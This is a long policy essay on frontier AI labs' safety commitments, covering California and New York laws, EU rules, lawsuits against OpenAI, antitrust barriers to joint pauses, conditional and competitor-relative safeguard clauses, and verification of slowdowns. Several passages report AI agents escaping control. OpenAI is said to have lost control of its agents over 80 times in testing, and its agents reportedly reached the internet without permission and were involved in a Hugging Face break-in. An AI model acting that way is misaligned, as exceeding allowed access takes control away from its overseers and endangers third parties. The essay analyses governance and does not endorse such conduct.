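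Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model had shown none in testing. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

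OpenAI had exposed itself to this accusation partly by being cautious. It wrote in the model's system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level, but it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. If it had waited for proof, the Midas Project would have had no case. Staff who remember this may hesitate to rate the next doubtful model High, much as Karnofsky felt pressure at Anthropic not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. However, OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework before the launch and explaining why.

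### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their developers had promised, but the final version dropped this ban.

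The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state, because it directly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce serious risks. One way to comply is to follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which includes writing a safety framework and following it. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

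### Deceptive promises

Even without these laws, a lab could face legal action for misleading people about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and states have similar laws. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to.

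The FTC has often applied this rule to privacy policies. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of promising not to share customers' personal information, then rewriting the policy and renting out information it had already collected. Habryka used a very similar example to criticise Anthropic for dropping its pause promise. The comparison would be weaker in court, because Gateway applied its new policy to information customers had already handed over, while Anthropic announced new rules for future models. A regulator would also have to show that the promise had mattered to people buying Claude.

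California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

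The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53, possibly because the older laws suit the case better. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and most of the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report involve death or injury. Unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring penalties equal to the largest single fine under SB 53. A misleading statement to millions of customers could involve far more than 400 violations.

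OpenAI would have faced part of California's lawsuit even if it had never promised anything, because the nuisance claim concerns what its agents did. Only the claim that it misled people depends on its safety statements. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major lab has found. Other labs' models did misbehave in similar ways, but regulators haven't ignored those labs. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports of an FTC investigation covering several developers.

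Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT and deceiving users about the dangers (Fortune, 2026). Neither state is trying to make OpenAI drop a safety commitment, so these lawsuits, unlike the Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic, aren't targeted pressure.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI is the clearest example of a rival using a lab's promises against it in court. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million, and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity instead of private profit. He eventually asked for well over $100 billion. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of trying to hold back a competitor.

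In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the founding promises were binding. Musk could bring these claims because, unlike most rivals of a lab, he had been a founder and donor. Although OpenAI won, it spent about two years defending itself, and the case made private emails and its president's diary entries public.

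California gained more from the same promises by negotiating. In October 2025, after a year-and-a-half investigation, Bonta announced that his office had won concessions on OpenAI's restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions assurances that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety.

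### Do careful labs now write less?

Suppose one lab publishes 20 specific safeguards and fails to carry out two of them, while a competitor publishes three vague ones and carries out all three. The first lab is probably safer, but only it has broken SB 53, which gives it good reason to publish a shorter list next time.

Some of Anthropic's wording looks like the result of such advice. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from the policy, and notes in a footnote that the policy doesn't use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. This separation helps Anthropic legally, because missing a goal in the voluntary policy doesn't automatically violate the framework that California enforces.

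Anthropic, however, says it keeps the documents separate so that the policy can concentrate on the most severe risks, and it attributes the looser commitments to competition. The dates somewhat support this, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, about seven months before SB 53 became law. The separation also gives only partial protection, because the ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, including a voluntary policy. The wording is therefore good evidence that Anthropic thought about its legal obligations, but weak evidence that those obligations caused it to promise less.

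Anthropic's prospectus may be a better example. Mowshowitz thought it played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, so their lawyers have a strong reason to remove ambitious promises.

SB 53 also binds a careful lab's rivals. Large developers used to be free to publish no framework, but now they must publish one, explain any important changes and report serious incidents. However, the law holds each company only to its own framework, so a careless lab can comply by making weak promises and keeping them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Rules like Europe's protect a careful lab more, because a rival can't escape them by writing a weaker framework.

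SB 53 makes a lab's promises more believable. Outsiders can't see whether a lab is following its framework, but some employees can, and the law protects those who report a violation. That makes lying riskier for the lab, more because it could be exposed than because it could be fined $1 million.

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a law it opposed before the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August, it said the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may have learned from the incident, wanted to placate legislators, or wanted competitors to bear the cost of the safeguards it was now paying for. If cost was a motive, a lab that has accepted expensive safeguards gains a commercial reason to support regulation.

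### Why labs don't simply agree to pause

Labs could avoid many of the problems of holding back alone by agreeing to stop together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them.

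A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of a pause proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
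| Pausing agreement | Labs contract to notify each other of dangerous results and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, and a failure at one lab can stop the others | Uncertain, though easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders labs to pause | None |

A shared understanding between competitors can be an unlawful agreement even without a signed contract, but competitors who only watch each other and behave alike haven't necessarily agreed to anything. Altman and Hassabis probably didn't break the law merely by publicly endorsing Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026. A plaintiff would have had a much better case if their companies had talked privately and then all stopped training on the same day.

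In an older example, OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead argues that assisting the other project would presumably need that project's consent, which could turn a unilateral promise into an agreement between competitors.

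Labs also can't count on a court to accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the industry. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs who win, such as customers harmed by a pause, can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials approve of the pause.

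Labs in a joint pause would want to notify each other, check that everyone had stopped and penalise cheats. These arrangements would make the pause trustworthy, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are the best evidence of an agreement. The mutual pledges in the model by Han and colleagues would be among the hardest to defend.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, but he doesn't expect one soon. He also suggests several smaller changes. An existing statute gives joint research projects rule-of-reason treatment and can spare them triple damages, but it excludes agreements that limit output. Congress could add a narrow exception to that exclusion for temporary pauses in response to a specific danger. It could also extend the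 antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI risks.

Federal agencies could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for public comments on the subject. New guidelines could explain when a safety pause would receive rule-of-reason treatment. Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. The answer would show whether labs are right to fear that federal enforcers would object to a pause, though even a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers or states from suing.

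## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to sign a joint pause, but any lab can announce on its own what it will do if the others act in a specified way. Such a conditional commitment should be harder to exploit than an unconditional one, because it doesn't hold the lab back while a careless rival pulls ahead. But the condition can also release the lab from its promise during a race against a careless rival, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

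### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic sets out its conditional commitments in an appendix to its current policy. The strongest ones apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace the company's research staff. A doubling in the speed of AI progress, observed or expected, would also count as crossing it if automation were a plausible cause.

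| Anthropic's position when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| In a close race where every close competitor has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
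| In a close race where at least one close competitor is careless | No delay |

Anthropic makes a weaker promise that applies to models of any ability. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. GovAI welcomed this promise because it could raise standards.

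The last row of the table is the situation Anthropic feared when it dropped its promise to pause. It would keep its existing protections, and it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it went ahead largely because other labs' models were already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the risk report, which would have to compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it had done to get governments to act. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead unnoticed, but they don't require it to wait.

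The second row may also apply less often than it seems, because a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all four can is only 41%, and Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they can.

These scenarios may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had probably not met it. Both statements can be true because the appendix and the filing cover models that Anthropic has yet to build.

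Anthropic is probably in or near the situation where it promises no delay. It can hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else is close, since Google's best model outranked its own as recently as October. It is also not obvious that every close competitor has strong safeguards, since OpenAI's agents had twice reached the internet without permission since July. Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway, but nobody could have predicted that from the appendix.

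The filing also fits Karnofsky's complaint that the old pause trigger discouraged staff from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. With the trigger gone, Anthropic declared this threshold met before any existing model had clearly reached it. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to make it.

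### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

Anthropic's conditions describe when it will do more than its minimum, while several other labs have clauses that let them do less than planned if a competitor is careless. In a GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took some account of competitors' models when judging risk. The brief covers the frameworks in force in October 2025, and labs revise them often.

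OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, so this clause may change or disappear.

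In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. The new version still allowed weaker security for a model if publicly available models with weaker security were at least as capable. This exception is easier to defend than most, because a thief who can get an equally good model elsewhere gains little by stealing Google's.

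Taken literally, Meta's framework went furthest. A model reached its critical threshold only if a catastrophic attack "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies offered equally dangerous models and either was enough for the attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could happen without it. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice. Microsoft and Amazon wrote more loosely about how much a model adds to the tools people already have.

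All these clauses reduce a lab's exposure, since a rival that skimps on safety can't count on the lab to keep spending more. They might also deter skimping. Copying the opponent's last move did well in Fernández Domingos and Han's riskiest simulated races, where a player who provoked an unsafe move lost ground as a result. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard in response to a rival, however, that rival loses at most part of its cost advantage, while the public bears the added danger.

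### When the next dangerous model adds little

The case for such clauses depends on marginal risk. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company's refusal may achieve very little, and the money it spends on refusing could do more good elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this can be true, but point out that a lab has to get three judgments right before it can act on the argument.

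The lab has to know that the competitor's model has crossed a threshold, which is difficult even for its own models, as Anthropic found when it switched on its level 3 safeguards. It must also know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some safeguards secret and others can't be seen from outside. Finally, it has to estimate how much danger it would add by relaxing its own safeguards. Competitive pressure tempts the lab to overestimate the danger of rivals' models, and each overestimate gives it another reason to relax its safeguards.

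The final estimate depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, relaxing a safeguard adds risk unless attackers already know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it and wouldn't benefit from using both models together. Some attackers will use the chatbot they have heard of. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at steps where the other is weak.

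The marginal risk argument is much weaker for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users however bad competing chatbots are. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If one system has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, a second, independent system with the same risk raises the total chance to almost 2%. A lab could reasonably use the argument about a recipe that anyone can already get from another model, but not about the chance that its own agents will escape.

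Other industries seldom reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, whereas a lab reasoning this way compares itself with its most careless competitor.

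A lab that relaxes a safeguard might also have trouble in court, because it couldn't easily call a danger unforeseeable after building protections against it. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Precautions at any one mine wouldn't have saved him, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

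### How small steps add up

Even accurate judgments can lead to a bad result if each lab uses the others as its baseline. Williams and colleagues call the slow version of this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company adds a little risk and nobody tracks the total.

Suppose four labs each start with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. They take turns revising their safeguards, and each is allowed up to 10% more risk than its riskiest competitor, a difference everyone considers negligible. No framework contains such an allowance, but a lab that judges for itself what counts as a small increase could end up applying one.

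| Turn | Lab | Riskiest competitor (per 1,000) | Lab's own risk before | Lab's own risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | B | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 3 | C | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 4 | D | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 5 | A | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 6 | B | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.77 |
| 7 | C | 1.77 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| 8 | D | 1.95 | 1.46 | 2.14 |

After eight turns, the riskiest lab is more than twice as dangerous as any lab was at the start. The combined risk has risen from about 4 in 1,000 to about 7.5 in 1,000. Each lab can truthfully say that it is only 10% riskier than a competitor, but from the fourth turn on, every move raises the risk of the lab that makes it by 46%.

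OpenAI's clause would prevent this if every lab adopted it and applied it accurately, because a lab that must stay safer than the careless developer can approach that developer's level of risk but not exceed it. But mistakes could make risk rise again. Suppose each lab aims to be 5% less risky than its riskiest competitor but overestimates that competitor's risk by 15%. Each lab then ends up about 9% riskier than that competitor (0.95 × 1.15 = 1.0925). After eight turns the highest risk has again doubled, although every lab believes it has been safer than its riskiest competitor.

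A fixed baseline would stop the risk from climbing. If no lab could exceed the original level by more than 10%, the highest risk would stay at 1.1 in 1,000 however many turns they took. But a lab that keeps to a fixed standard gets no relief when a competitor ignores it, which is the problem that led labs to write these clauses.

### Offers to slow down together

In 2026 some labs began to offer a more hopeful kind of condition, saying they would slow down if others did. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did too. In July, employees of leading labs called for "pacing the frontier" in an open letter, and in September Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

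Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where there were legal obstacles. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. He wanted to give safety work enough time to keep up, without stopping training, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

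Anthropic committed to using the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did, and had begun working with some evaluators by November. This unilateral step is hard to exploit. Evaluators may embarrass the company, but rivals gain little as long as the evaluators keep its technical secrets. The step also helps other labs make conditional promises, because a competitor willing to slow down if Anthropic did would have some way to check whether Anthropic had.

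In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also favours a collective approach, combining action by the labs with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. It promises detailed proposals on pacing soon.

Anthropic's next step on its own is much smaller than the one it asks everyone to take. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its promise not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*. Over six generations of models, the voluntary wait would total 84 days and the legal one 360 to 540.

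Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the offer is absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the slower speed to 85. He may be right about the danger, but the wait is at least unconditional, and competitors can hardly reorganise their research to exploit two weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much delay Anthropic thinks it can't risk alone.

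### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead over China, so the size of that lead limits how long the democracies could wait. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that nobody has said which capabilities the lead refers to, how large it must be, or how long it must last.

How much a delay would hurt the United States depends on how its lead is measured. If the lead is the few months that separate comparable models, a six-month delay could erase it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI does more of the research, that computing power increasingly speeds up progress, so the United States could slow down now and still be able to move faster later.

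Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't. If four American labs each had an equal share, each would have 2.25 times as much as the pooled Chinese project, which is a far less comfortable lead. If export controls failed, the lead would shrink further. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. That is a sensible answer to people who say the United States can't risk any delay, but it leaves open when a lab should stop waiting.

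Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its promise to delay while it has a significant lead over other labs. It can test competitors' released models but not any stronger ones they haven't released. Suppose it thinks it is four months ahead and wants to keep a one-month lead, so it waits for three months. If a competitor has a hidden model that cuts the true lead to two months, Anthropic ends up a month behind. A rival that wants a leader to keep waiting therefore has a reason to exploit this kind of promise by hiding its progress.

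Anthropic guards against this by requiring clear evidence that nobody else is close, but a stricter requirement makes the promise apply less often. A delay limited by the lead is also short compared with the time needed to protect against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky estimates might be several years.

### Somebody has to go first

Labs can also get stuck waiting for each other. Suppose there are five, and each has promised to slow down once a certain number of the others have. One lab will slow down alone, and the other four will follow once one, two, three and four labs have slowed down, respectively. The first lab starts, the next one follows, and eventually all five slow down. But if the first lab decided to wait for one other lab, none of them would slow down, even though the other four promises were unchanged.

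In the second case, every lab can sincerely say that it supports a slowdown and is only waiting for its competitors. A lab that never meant to slow down can say the same, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition is a precaution or an excuse. Outsiders could tell more easily if labs said in advance what evidence they would accept. Anthropic admits that its appendix is "necessarily high-level and limited", and that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

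The labs could all start on an agreed date, but arranging one brings back the antitrust problem. Or one lab could begin with a step small enough to take alone, as Osgood recommended to the nuclear powers. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be that step if Anthropic lengthened it as competitors adopted their own.

### What verification would have to show

If a lab has promised to slow down when others do, evaluators would have to see how each competitor divides all its computing power, including any it rents. If they checked only the largest training runs, a competitor could halt a well-publicised one and move the chips to smaller experiments that improve its models just as much. Evaluators would also need access to records of how each company uses its own models, since a company could break a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait through internal use alone. If the promise depends on competitors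 having strong safeguards, somebody has to test every lab's safeguards to the same standard.

The evidence has to arrive quickly, too. If evaluators report every three months and the leading lab is three months ahead, a rival that cheats could catch up before anyone else finds out. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is too slow for this purpose. Evaluators working inside the labs could warn the other labs within days, if their agreements allow it.

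Evaluators would have to be careful about what they pass on, because in some race models competitors cut safety when they learn that they are close to each other. Evaluators can confirm that a lab has slowed down, or that its safeguards work, without revealing how good its best model is. But confirming that a lab is clearly ahead would reveal something about every lab's position. A promise that depends on how rivals behave is therefore safer to verify than one that depends on which lab is ahead.
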